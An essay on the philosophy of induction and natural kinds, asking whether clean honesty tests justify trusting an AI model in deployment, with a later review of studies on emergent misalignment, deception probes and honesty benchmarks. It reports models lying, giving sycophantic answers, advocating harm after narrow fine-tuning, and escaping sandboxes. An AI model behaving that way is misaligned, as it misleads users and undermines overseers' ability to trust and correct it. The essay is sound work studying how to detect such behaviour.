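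Sankey prefers a stricter theory by the philosopher Brian Ellis, in which natural kinds have sharp boundaries and all members of a kind share the same essential properties. Predictions about these properties succeed because the unobserved members have them too. Predictions about other properties can succeed if those properties depend on the essential ones, as the colour of ravens depends on their genes. If an observer mistakes an accidental property for an essential one, a prediction about it may fail.

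This theory gives more support to exceptionless conclusions than the other theories of natural kinds considered here, but it is also the hardest to apply outside physics and chemistry. Even in chemistry, philosophers debate how well the standard examples support the idea that microstructure alone defines a kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*.

Sankey was once inclined to believe that induction is reliable only where natural kinds underlie it, but has given up this view. Someone whose potted plant has thrived whenever they watered it can reasonably expect watering to work again without knowing what kind of plant it is. He now claims only that natural kinds explain why a large and important class of inductions is reliable.

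A further question is whether a category only has to match a real kind or whether people also need a reason to believe that it does. Sankey thinks a match is enough, because the structure of the world makes the inference reliable. Bassford, in *An Intuitive Solution to the Problem of Induction*, disagrees. He imagines a medical student who has learned a concept in the style of "grue" instead of the concept of lung cancer. It covers something that is exactly like lung cancer until a certain date and like a flamingo after that. The student would notice the same details on an X-ray with either concept, so the fact that lung cancer is a real kind doesn't explain what entitles the student to use the ordinary one.

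Bassford's standard seems more useful than Sankey's for evaluating AI models. On Sankey's view, a developer could be justified in generalising even if its definition of deception matched a real kind only by luck. But a regulator deciding whether to trust that definition needs evidence that it matches a real kind.

### What kind of act, and what kind of system?

The claim "this model never deceives" depends on two classifications. One sorts acts as deceptive or not, and the other sorts systems into kinds, which determines what kind of thing "this model" is.

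Acts can look alike but have different causes, as dew and guttation do. The false message about a refund in the earlier example could come from confusion, habit or an attempt to influence the customer. Because these causes differ, the frequencies of the three kinds of reply will probably change in different ways when the situation changes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 40 contained a false statement. Suppose 37 of these came from confusion or habit and three from attempts to influence the user. The developer then gives the model a job where lies are useful ten times as often. Confusion and habit might still produce 37 false statements per 1,000 conversations, while attempts to influence the user rise to 30. The total would be 67, which nobody could have predicted from the combined rate of 40 alone. A developer who had sorted the statements by cause would at least have known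 which part of the rate to worry about.

Quine's point about ravens raises a different problem. Even if deceptive replies form a kind, replies that are not deceptive may have as little in common as things that are not ravens. They include recipes, poems, refusals and correct sums. A test that finds no deception usually shows only that a reply belongs to this mixed group, so 10,000 such tests may not provide 10,000 instances of any projectible category. "Telling the truth when a lie would have helped" is a more promising category, because such replies could have a common cause. Using it would also lead evaluators to run tests in which a lie would help, which Popper would have called severe.

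How we classify systems matters because the tests and the million uses have to involve the same kind of thing, and a shared product name doesn't guarantee that. If the underlying model stays the same, its past behaviour could be evidence about its future behaviour, as with Sankey's potted plant. But the plant's owner has seen it thrive only on a sunny windowsill, and needs to know what kind of plant it is to predict how it will do in a dark hallway.

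In the same way, a model that has been honest in 10,000 short conversations might belong with models that are honest in conversations of any length, or with models that are honest only in short ones. To find out which, a supporter of objective classification would look for the cause of the honesty, as Koch looked for the cause of cholera. If the cause also operates in long conversations, the developer has a reason to extend the short-conversation results to them.

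A developer could get one classification right and the other wrong. It might define deception well but not know what makes its model honest, or it might understand the model well but use a definition of deception that leaves out misleading silence.

### Is the claim true only by definition?

The obvious objection to McCaskey is that he makes universal claims certain by defining categories to exclude the exceptions. A developer could likewise define an "honest model" as one that never deceives, which would make "honest models never deceive" certain without any testing. But the definition wouldn't help a customer determine whether a particular model is honest.

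Probability makes the objection precise. Let H be the claim that this model belongs to the class of honest models. After the tests,

P(never deceives) = P(H) × P(never deceives | H) + P(not H) × P(never deceives | not H)

By definition, the probability of never deceiving is 1 for a model in the class and 0 for a model outside it, so the equation reduces to P(never deceives) = P(H). In one of the earlier calculations, 10,000 clean tests raised this probability only from 1% to about 1.1%, and the new definition doesn't change that. The risk is as large as before, but it has moved from the generalisation to whether the model belongs to the class.

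The developer can also reclassify acts instead of systems, as it does when it calls each embarrassing reply "confusion". McCaskey explicitly allows both moves, writing that an exception would remove an instance from the subject class or the predicate class.

In one of McCaskey's own examples, the physicist Lord Kelvin defined tides in 1882 as motions of water caused by the attraction of the sun and the moon. As McCaskey notes, this made certain and universal statements about tides possible, but Kelvin still couldn't tell a sea captain for sure where the water level would be, because air pressure, temperature and passing ships affect it too. Learning that the missing water was not part of a tide doesn't help a captain who has run aground, just as learning that the model was only confused doesn't help a customer who has lost money over a refund.

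McCaskey answers part of this objection in his discussion of Ohm's law. Electrical resistance is by definition the ratio of voltage to current:

R = V / I

McCaskey asks whether scientists can simply define laws into existence, and replies with the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1873 remark that the term "resistance" would have had no scientific value if Ohm had not shown by experiment that it corresponds to "a real physical quantity". Anyone can divide a voltage by a current, but Ohm discovered that in many conductors the ratio stays the same when the current changes, which no definition could have made happen. McCaskey adds that scientists now ask whether a particular device is a resistor, rather than whether all resistors obey Ohm's law.

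This is a good answer to the charge that such claims are empty. It also rules out the developer's definition of an honest model, because that definition identifies nothing in the model apart from the behaviour it is supposed to predict. A better definition would name a cause that people can detect independently, as a doctor can find Koch's bacterium before the illness is over. It should also predict behaviour that was not used to write the definition, which is close to Whewell's test of consilience.

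If H means that the model has a mechanism of this kind, P(never deceives | H) is no longer 1 by definition, and researchers have to establish it by studying other models that have the mechanism. But H might then be much easier to check. Suppose that, after inspection, there is a 95% probability that the model has the mechanism, and that a model with the mechanism has a 99% chance of completing a million uses without deceiving anyone. The probability of that outcome for this model is then at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Both figures are invented, but they illustrate how a good classification could support a conclusion that 10,000 clean tests cannot.

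McCaskey does not directly address the complaint that the risk has only moved, but his answer can be reconstructed from two passages in his 2020 paper. In one, he imagines a team that studies an occasionally failing chemical process for a year and discovers that a particular isotope causes the failures. On this reconstruction, the team can now say that the process never fails in that way with material free of the isotope, and the risk has moved to whether a given batch contains it. This is progress because they can test the batch before they use it.

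In the other passage, at the end of the paper, McCaskey urges philosophers to limit induction to reaching universal conclusions from particular cases. He doesn't count everyday predictions, such as that a friend will love some new doughnuts, as induction. He would therefore probably say that induction establishes that magnets attract iron, but that whether this bar is a magnet, and will still be one next year, is a separate question. By the same reasoning, induction alone could not make "this model never deceives" certain, because that is a claim about one particular system. Induction could at most show that models of a certain kind never deceive, and the developer would still have to show that its model is of that kind and remains so after each update.

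## Can induction be warranted without objective categories?

Opinion polls seem to show that observed cases can be evidence about unobserved ones without any real similarity between them, contrary to what the case for objective categories assumes. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 names at random from a list of a million voters and finds that 520 of these people own a bicycle or have a surname with seven letters. About 52% of everyone on the list probably fits the same description, give or take three percentage points, even though the people who fit it need have nothing else in common.

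### Sampling inference and kind inference

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in his 2011 chapter "Induction, Samples, and Kinds" that philosophers have confused two ways of generalising. Sampling inference starts from a random sample, as in the poll. *Week 12* (2011), a philosophy of science course post, describes the randomness as a "bridge" from the observed cases to the rest. Kind inference starts from one or a few members of a kind and relies on a dependence between their properties. Slater and Borghini, in their *Introduction* to the volume that contains the chapter, explain that the number of instances is then irrelevant in principle, because one instance supports the whole generalisation if it is enough to establish the dependence.

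A pollster who has asked one voter knows almost nothing about the electorate, and each additional response makes the estimate more precise. But a chemist who has melted one pure sample of bismuth can predict the melting point of other pure samples, because melting point depends on the element. If there is a 98% chance that all pure samples of an element melt at the same temperature, one accurate measurement gives at least a 98% chance that the next sample will match. More measurements mainly guard against an impure sample or a faulty thermometer.

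Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, tested how well sampling inference works for arbitrary categories. They simulated a population of 10,000 objects, assigned some of them to a set G at random, and drew a random sample of 100. In the worst case, when half the population was in G, the sample's share of Gs differed from the population's by just under four percentage points on average. They point out that this result holds however mixed the members of G are, as long as the choice of sample doesn't depend on membership in G.

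Besides a random sample, the result requires what Thorn and Schurz call domain stability, which means that an object's intrinsic properties (those that concern only the object and its parts) are the same whichever objects the observer draws. To show how a sample can misrepresent a category even when this holds, they define a set G* that contains the sampled objects that are in G and the unsampled objects that are not. If the whole population is in G and the sample is 1% of it, then every sampled object is in G* and no unsampled object is, so the sample overstates G*'s share of the population by 99 percentage points.

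Induction with grue fails in much the same way. A green emerald examined before T is grue, but it would not have been grue if nobody had examined it by then. A sample of examined green emeralds therefore can't show how common grue is among the unexamined ones. Godfrey-Smith likewise explains grue as an observation selection effect, in which the way people collect cases produces the pattern they find. Neither explanation requires green things to form a natural kind.

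A defender of objective categories can reply that sampling inference still relies on an objective distinction. Thorn and Schurz say that greenness is intrinsic and grueness is not, and that anyone who disagreed would be making a factual mistake, whatever words they grew up with. So sampling inference does depend on a fact about the category, namely that sampling does not affect which things belong to it. But this is a much weaker requirement than being a natural kind, and "owns a bicycle or has a surname with seven letters" meets it.

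### Auditing conversations and testing before release

An AI evaluation can rely on either form of inference. Suppose the developer releases its model, stores a million conversations from September, and grades a random 10,000 of them. The model has already replied, so picking a conversation for grading cannot change the reply, even if the model can recognise tests. This is sampling inference, so the developer can use any category, however odd.

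If 400 of the 10,000 sampled conversations fall in the category "misleading or mentions Belgium", then about 40,000 of September's million do too, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 3,800. That 4% could consist of 1% that are misleading and another 3% that mention Belgium. If a travel firm's customers then double the mentions of Belgium in October, the category will cover 7% of conversations, even though the share that are misleading is still 1%.

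The audit was accurate for September, but it gave no reason to expect the same rate in October. The category "misleading" by itself might better support a prediction about October, but only if whatever made the model mislead people in September still affects it in October.

The 10,000 clean tests before release are different, because none of them is a random draw from the million uses. Sampling inference supports conclusions about further tests of the same design, to which the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies. The step from the tests to the uses is a kind inference, since it assumes that the model's honesty depends on something the tests and the uses share. Good evidence of this dependence would make the number of tests much less important, but without it even a million tests of the same design wouldn't be enough. A developer that cites the number of tests to justify trusting the model in real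 use is treating a kind inference as a sampling inference.

The developer could avoid relying on an objective category by deciding in advance to grade a random 1% of the million uses as they happen. The developer could then estimate the rate across all million uses even if the category were arbitrary, but only after the conversations had taken place.

Even a perfectly random sample of inputs and outputs doesn't show what rule produced the outputs. Thorn and Schurz discuss an example by the philosopher Johannesson, in which a device takes a whole number from zero to a million and returns 0 or 1. An observer draws 1,000 input-output pairs at random. As in Goodman's riddle, rival functions fit every pair in the sample, and Thorn and Schurz conclude that the sample supports none of them unless the observer already has some idea which functions the device is likely to compute. Yet the share of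 1s in the sample is a good guide to the share among all the pairs. Similarly, a random audit can estimate how often a model misleads people without showing what determines when it does.

Natural categories have an advantage when samples are small. In another simulation, Thorn and Schurz generated populations of a million objects, each described by four measurements and scattered around one of eight prototypes. One set of categories divided the range of a single measurement into eight equal slices, while a more natural set grouped objects that were close together on all four. With small samples, estimates of each category's share of the population were slightly more accurate for the natural set, but the advantage faded as the samples grew. The simulation did not test the main attraction of kinds, which is that knowing an object's kind helps people predict its other properties.

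### Norton's material theory

According to the philosopher of science John Norton's material theory of induction, facts about the particular subject warrant each inductive inference, and no universal rule does. In *Author's responses*, Norton (2021) considers the rule that if all observed Fs have been G, the next F will be G. He thinks this rule would almost always give a false result if F and G could be anything. It seems reliable because philosophers illustrate it with examples such as green emeralds, which they choose carefully using background facts.

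Alan Baker, another philosopher, suggests treating such rules as defaults that people may follow until they have a reason not to. Campbell and Franklin similarly hold that people can rely on a sample unless they have good reason to think it biased. Norton replies that a default makes sense only if it is mostly right. He thinks anyone who uses a rule has to show each time that it suits the subject.

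His main example, from *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated*, is Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. In the early 20th century, she and a few other chemists had prepared only tiny amounts of this salt. They saw that its crystals had the same form as those of barium chloride, and concluded that this was true of radium chloride in general.

There were too few samples for their number to justify this conclusion. Most other descriptions of the same crystals could not have been generalised either. The crystals were in Paris and Curie had made them, but it would have been absurd to conclude the same of all radium chloride.

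Crystal form was different because of what mineralogists had learned over more than a century. René Just Haüy had proposed that every solid substance of definite composition has a characteristic crystalline form. The exceptions are polymorphic substances, which crystallise in several forms, as carbon does in diamond and graphite. Norton therefore relies on a weaker version of Haüy's principle, that each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic form.

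The inference then has three premises:

1. Radium chloride is a crystalline substance.
2. Each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form.
3. The observed samples belong to the monoclinic family, the same crystal family as barium chloride.

So, probably, all radium chloride crystals are monoclinic. The second premise is the local fact that warrants the step from a few samples to all of them. It also shows where the inference could go wrong. The mineralogy of the time held that any radium chloride crystal had to belong to one of the known families, so the only risk was that some belonged to a family other than the monoclinic.

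Pat Corvini, who thinks that induction is about forming the right concepts, criticised Norton's account of this case. She thinks his emphasis on risk is a mistake, while Norton thinks that risk is part of what makes an inference inductive, because the conclusion goes beyond the premises. His one change in response was to say that the chemists' conclusion covered only samples "prepared under comparable conditions". That phrase leaves many conditions unspecified, including how hot the solution was, how fast it evaporated, what impurities it contained and what the vessel was made of. Curie took a small risk that one of these would matter.

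The developer's clean tests can also be described in many ways. The model was honest, but it was also honest in English, in September, with testers, for at most 100 replies. To infer that the model will be honest across the million uses, the developer needs a fact that plays the role of Haüy's principle. One candidate is that models trained in this way generally behave the same in long conversations as in short ones. The developer could instead limit its claim to "comparable conditions", but it would have to explain which of the million uses are comparable.

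For Norton, a fact warrants an inference whether or not anyone knows the fact. Scientists who don't know it may assume it provisionally, but they take on an "evidential debt", meaning that they must later support the assumption with further research. A developer takes on such a debt if it releases a model on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in long conversations as in short ones, and its customers may be harmed if the assumption is false.

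### Does objective classification return as a background fact?

McCaskey agrees with Norton that treating induction formally has caused much trouble. But he thinks Norton is wrong to say that philosophers have done so for thousands of years, because Aristotle, Cicero and others had non-formal accounts. In his published reply, Norton welcomes this history but denies that it is the history of his own theory. For Norton, induction leads from some propositions to others and local background facts warrant it, whereas McCaskey's version depends on forming concepts and leads to statements without exceptions.

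They agree more about the Curie case than this contrast suggests. Norton accepts that an inference like Curie's works only with projectible properties, and that earlier crystallographers had done the hard work of finding them. Haüy's principle is about substances and their crystalline forms, so nobody could have used it without a good way of sorting both. In this example, then, the inference does rely on objective classification as a background fact.

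Other local facts can warrant an induction without a natural kind. Slater and Borghini imagine a factory that stamps out perfect copies of a widget, and note that few people would call the widgets a natural kind. Yet someone who weighs one widget can predict the weight of the others because the same machine made them all, and on Norton's theory that fact is enough to warrant the prediction.

A supporter of objective categories could answer that "products of this machine" is an objective category, since its members have a common cause. If so, the disagreement is largely about words. But this requirement is much weaker than McCaskey's, because the machine might still produce a faulty widget tomorrow.

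Norton also thinks that finding the right category is often only a small part of an induction. The observed motions of the planets support Einstein's theory of curved spacetime, and the lines in hydrogen's spectrum support the Schrödinger equation. In neither case did physicists simply extend an observed property to new instances. These examples are a good reason not to treat all induction as classification. But the developer does want to extend an observed property, honesty, from its tests to the million uses, so the choice of category is still central to that inference.

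### A regular pattern that no known fact explains

The philosopher Richard Dawid criticised Norton's theory in 2015 with a case in which induction seems reasonable but no local fact supports it. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* sets out the objection, which uses one of Norton's own thought experiments. A point-sized mass sits on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there indefinitely or to slide off at any time in any direction, and they give no probabilities for these outcomes.

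Suppose the mass slides off after 16.8 seconds in each of 20,000 trials. Most people would expect the same in the next trial. But nothing in the physics favours 16.8 seconds over any other time, so Norton's theory seems to imply that this expectation has no warrant.

Norton answers that the pattern might lead scientists to doubt that their physics is complete. They would then look for a better theory, which could supply the missing fact. Scientists who remained certain that the physics was complete would have no reason to expect 16.8 seconds again. He compares them to a gambler who is certain that roulette spins are independent and so has no reason to expect black again, even after 20,000 blacks in a row.

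*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* rejects this comparison because the gambler knows the probability of black on each spin, whereas the physics of the dome gives no probabilities. It proposes a different defence of Norton, adapting Williams and Stove's counting argument to this one experiment. In any finite series of trials, well over 99% of the possible samples of 20,000 trials match the whole series to within one percentage point in how often the mass slides off at 16.8 seconds. The article treats this as a local fact that supports the prediction, unless there is reason to suspect the sample.

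This defence assumes the scientists already know they are using genuine scientific categories. Otherwise the counting would equally support a grue-like pattern that changes after trial 20,000. The defence may answer Dawid's objection to Norton's theory, but it can't show that induction works without good categories.

The developer is in a similar position if its understanding of training allows for both honest and deceptive models but gives no probability for either. By Norton's stricter answer, 10,000 clean tests would then be no evidence about the million uses. That seems too harsh, but the counting defence doesn't help much either, because the developer chose the tests itself and has reason to suspect they are unlike real use.

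### Kinds for a purpose

Some philosophers accept that induction needs suitable categories but expect less of them than McCaskey or Boyd do. Ingo Brigandt, a pragmatist about kinds, judges a category by how well it serves the purposes scientists use it for, such as predicting or explaining certain things. Different kinds can therefore meet different standards.

Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, defines a natural kind relative to a domain of enquiry. Roughly, a category is a natural kind for a domain if it belongs to a system of categories that makes prediction and explanation successful there, and any system without it would do worse. So a category could be a natural kind in one domain but not in another. Although scientists choose which domain to study, whether their predictions come true doesn't depend on what they agree on.

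Slater, in *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, notes that there are now so many theories of natural kinds that some people think the concept is no longer useful. His own account requires a stable cluster of properties, in which having some of the properties makes the others likely across the circumstances that matter for the purpose at hand. Unlike Boyd, he doesn't require a mechanism that keeps the cluster together. Electrons support his view, because they all have the same charge, mass and spin, which makes them ideal for induction, but physicists don't know of any mechanism that holds these properties together.

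A disease can also be a useful category before anyone knows its cause. Slater and Borghini describe an essay by the philosopher Neil Williams on rheumatoid arthritis, which doctors at the time diagnosed if a patient had four of seven features. Two patients with the same diagnosis could therefore share only one feature. Williams doubts that doctors would have to stop treating it as a single disease if its symptoms turned out to have no common cause. As long as the features tend to occur together, the diagnosis can still help doctors predict what will happen to similar patients.

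Artificial things can belong to natural kinds. Slater and Borghini quote the philosopher Joseph LaPorte, who counts laboratory-made diamonds and the synthetic element technetium as members of natural kinds, but not mud or dust, though both occur in nature. So being built by people doesn't by itself prevent language models from forming natural kinds.

For a shop that wants honest answers about refunds, Slater's idea could be put as follows. Let A and B be features of a model that testers can check, such as admitting mistakes and correcting a customer's false belief. Let C be honesty in a conversation about refunds. The cluster is stable enough for the shop if

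P(C | A, B, c) ≥ 0.999

for every condition c that the shop expects. The shop could then rely on A and B without knowing why they go with C. However, this threshold would allow up to 1,000 dishonest conversations in a million, and it says nothing about conditions that the shop does not expect.

Boyd or McCaskey could reply that people who don't know why a cluster is stable can't tell where its stability will end. If the shop gives the model access to customers' email accounts, the shop has to test whether A and B still go with C. Someone who understood the cause of the model's honesty might know the answer beforehand. This is a strong objection to relying on a stable cluster under new conditions, but a weak one to using it where people have already checked it.

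Norton would object to giving purposes any role in the warrant, because he thinks they determine only which inferences interest people, not which are good. Slater and Magnus can accept most of this. A shop's purposes determine which conditions matter and how many failures it will tolerate, but whether honesty is stable under those conditions doesn't depend on those purposes. So the pragmatist accounts drop essences and known mechanisms but still require the category to match something real.

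The table applies these positions to the developer's 10,000 clean tests, none of which comes from the million uses. It also includes Boyd's causal clusters and McCaskey's objective definitions for comparison.

| Position | What it requires of a category | Rate claim about the uses | Generic claim | Universal claim about the uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling inference | Sampling must not affect which cases belong to it | No, only about further tests of the same design | No, because a frequency alone doesn't show what is characteristic | No |
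| Kind inference | Its members' properties must depend on one another | Yes, if honesty depends on something the tests and uses share | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the dependence has no exceptions |
| Material theory | A true local fact must connect its observed and unobserved members | Yes, if there is such a fact | Yes, if there is such a fact | Yes, with some risk, if the fact supports it and conditions are comparable |
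| Kinds relative to a domain | Prediction and explanation in the domain must be less successful without it | Yes, if the category already predicts well in that domain | Yes, within that domain | Not on the basis of past success alone |
| Stable clusters | Its properties must go together in the conditions that matter | Yes, where the cluster has proved stable | Yes, where the cluster has proved stable | Usually not |
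| Causal clusters | A mechanism must keep its properties together | Yes, if the mechanism also operates in the uses | Yes, if the mechanism also operates in the uses | Usually not |
| Objective definitions | Its definition must capture a cause or another real feature | Not what this theory means by induction | Not what this theory means by induction | Only for models of a well-defined kind, and the developer must show that its model is one |

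## Do AI behaviours and AI models fall into stable kinds?

On most of these positions, the developer can extend its clean test results to the million uses only if honesty depends on something the tests and the uses share. Whether it does is an empirical question, and part of that question is whether different forms of deception, such as inventing facts, leaving them out and agreeing with a mistaken user, have a common cause in language models.

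Whether AI behaviours fall into stable kinds affects how much a clean test for one behaviour shows about another. Suppose 20% of models invent facts and 20% mislead people by omission, and tests show that one model doesn't invent facts. If 90% of the models that mislead by omission also invent facts, the chance that this model misleads by omission falls to 2.5%. If the two tendencies are unrelated, the chance stays at 20%.

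### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can look for a common cause by training a model to misbehave in one way and checking what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples, all of them insecure computer code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

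*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the emergent misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same bad code as material for a security course. The code's implied purpose therefore seems to have mattered, as well as the code itself.

The same paper proposes a common cause. At each step, a language model computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers call a fixed pattern across these numbers a direction, and they can remove it or add more of it while the model runs. The paper describes a small set of directions, a "persona subspace", that was common to four unrelated areas of bad training data and existed in the model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised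 the share to as much as 45.4%.

This is good evidence of a common cause, because the effect vanished without the suspected cause and appeared with it. But the experiment measured misalignment in general, and deception might not follow the general pattern.

Domingues and colleagues measured deception separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as wrong financial advice, and tested eight behaviours before and after. The test questions were always outside the subject of the training. As a control, they also fine-tuned copies on good answers, nearly always to the same questions. If a behaviour has rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they measure the change as

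Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Deception rose by 0.43 on average after training on bad examples and fell by 0.11 after training on good ones. Training on flattering answers also made other behaviours worse by 0.33 on average, and training on invented answers made them worse by 0.31.

A single statistical factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation in how the eight behaviours changed, so models that got worse in one respect tended to get worse in the others. A second factor, which consisted mostly of deception, accounted for another 9.8%. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 0.425 but no other behaviour rose by more than 0.07. Someone who had checked only the other seven behaviours would have concluded that fine-tuning had done little harm.

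Grading errors may explain part of this separation. The two graders were both language models, and their deception labels agreed only modestly with a person's (κ of 0.44 and 0.36, on at most 32 replies), though much better with each other's. All the deception questions came from MASK, Ren and colleagues' benchmark for explicit lying, so the results provide no evidence about deception by omission.

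Fine-tuning experiments show that one intervention can change many behaviours at once, but those behaviours could still have separate causes in a model with ordinary training. Similarly, alcohol impairs both speech and balance, yet many people with a speech problem have normal balance.

### Detectors trained on one form of deception

Researchers can compare forms of deception more directly with a detector called a probe. They record a model's activations during honest and deceptive replies, then find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. If the same weights also detect a form of deception absent from the training examples, the two forms probably leave a common trace in the model. The usual score is again AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5.

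*Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science and history. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies the model was instructed to tell with deception in scenarios that only gave it a reason to deceive.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of true and false statements, including logic, fiction and ethics. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, they asked a model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie.

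Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, began by testing a standard probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, including some from MASK. The probe is trained to distinguish a model told to pretend to be honest from one told to pretend to be deceptive.

| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rift* | Lies about geography | Lies about science and history | 1.0 |
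| Luikham | Uninstructed deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Luikham | Instructed deception | Uninstructed deception | 0.918 |
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Instructions to pretend | MASK lies about known facts | 0.374 |

The high scores come from comparisons between the most similar cases. *Rift* warns that its perfect score may reflect a template that all the lies shared, and its model was very small. Luikham's two settings each contained both fabrications and omissions, so the probes transferred between settings rather than between forms. When a probe trained on instructed deception also had to identify the form, it recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

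Ying and colleagues' probe was barely better than guessing on sycophantic lies. The score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

Ying and colleagues nevertheless believe that the model's activations contain a general pattern for truthfulness. A single probe trained on all their categories did well on every one, so they argue that probes trained on fewer categories had just not detected the general pattern. But a probe that can weight thousands of activations might combine a separate clue for each category, much as "misleading or mentions Belgium" combines two unrelated properties. Adding the general pattern to the model's activations also made its answers slightly worse, while adding patterns specific to one category improved them. The general pattern may therefore be a by-product of truthfulness rather than a cause.

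Luikham did find a causal link, but only between instructed and uninstructed settings. Adding the pattern for instructed fabrication to the model's activations raised the average fabrication score in uninstructed scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting the pattern for instructed omission reduced the omission score from 50 to 17. This suggests that instructed and spontaneous lies have much the same cause, at least in the one model Luikham studied. This should reassure evaluators who use instructed lies because they are easy to collect.

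The best universal probe Natarajan and colleagues found raised the average score across their ten sets only from 0.69 to 0.72. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised it to 0.80, but they chose after seeing the results, so that gain is probably overstated. Probes trained on examples from the set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This suggests that the activations contain plenty of information about each set, but much of it does not carry over to the others.

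*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a preregistered test that rejected the hypothesis of a single universal deception direction in all four models studied. Probes restricted to one direction scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes that combined five or more exceeded 0.90. Training on more styles of deception also raised scores on styles left out of training by about 0.06. Rheumatoid arthritis is similarly diagnosed from several features, none of which is present in every patient.

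### Honesty scores across models

If a single trait determined how honest a model is, models that did well on one honesty test should do well on others. There is little direct evidence on this. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK honesty scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the impostor, who must deceive the other players. Models with higher scores won slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.16. But with so few models, the data are compatible with any true correlation from about −0.67 to 0.45. The game also rewards skill at deception when the rules call for it, and an honest model could have that skill too.

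*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* reports that two measures of deception, one of inconsistency in a model's answers and one of systematic bias in them, rose together in most models as the questions got harder. A common cause could explain this, but harder questions might also raise each measure for a different reason. The parallel rise also doesn't show that models scoring high on one measure score high on the other when the difficulty stays the same.

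Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the safety benchmarks under seven labels, including bias and refusal but not honesty. Benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models very differently. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared label did.

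Scores on one well-known bias test even correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical question is whether John or Maria is the strong one, when the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Scores on two honesty tests could likewise correlate because the tests use the same grader or require the same ability, so even a high correlation would not prove that the behaviours they test have a common cause.

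Narrow categories of behaviour can be more coherent than broad ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that the benchmarks measure three traits rather than one. Scores on two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89, so for these tests "refusal" is a better category for prediction than "safety".

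Comparisons of only a few models can be badly misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation between two tests of AI agents of −0.64 across the first seven models, but 0.02 across all 18. The comparison of MASK scores with the impostor game covers only 12 models, so it is weak evidence either way.

On the present evidence, deception by language models looks like a loose cluster of behaviours rather than a single kind. Lies about different topics seem closely related, as do instructed and spontaneous lies, but sycophantic lies seem less closely related to the others. A developer whose model passes 10,000 tests for explicit lies therefore has some reason to expect few lies on untested topics. The developer has much less reason to expect few sycophantic lies, such as falsely agreeing with a confident customer, and these need their own tests.

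### New versions, copies and tools

A developer can extend its results to other models only if the models are also alike in the relevant way. One argument in AI safety is that induction is poorly suited to studying AI models because they change faster than anyone can establish generalisations about them. Astronomers observed the same planets for centuries before Newton explained their motions, whereas Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. The pace may increase as AI models do more of the work of building their successors.

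Rapid change doesn't rule out induction if some features persist. Influenza viruses change every year, but virologists can still generalise usefully about them because they know which parts tend to change. How strong the argument is therefore depends on what changes between models, and by how much.

Scores can change a great deal between versions of a model. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. The newer GPT-5 scored 0.14, the lowest of all the models tested, although it was also the most factually accurate. Two recent Mistral models scored 0.21, compared with 0.41 for one from the previous generation. Behaviour can also improve, as it did when sandbox escapes fell between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. An old score is therefore a poor estimate of a new version's rate, even if both versions took the same test.

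Fine-tuned copies seem safer to generalise about, as long as the new training data are harmless. Across the 104 copies that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers, misbehaviour fell by only 0.02 on average. One copy, trained on secure code, got worse by 0.275, but no other got worse by more than 0.09. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents could therefore expect little change in misbehaviour, but it could not rule out a large increase.

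Models differed much more in how they reacted to bad examples, with average changes ranging from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Two older Qwen models changed by about 0.2, so resistance to bad training data is not a stable feature of the Qwen family. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed less only because the fine-tuning method reached fewer of its parts.

Some of the effect of fine-tuning may be predictable from the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict which questions would later receive more aligned answers than others.

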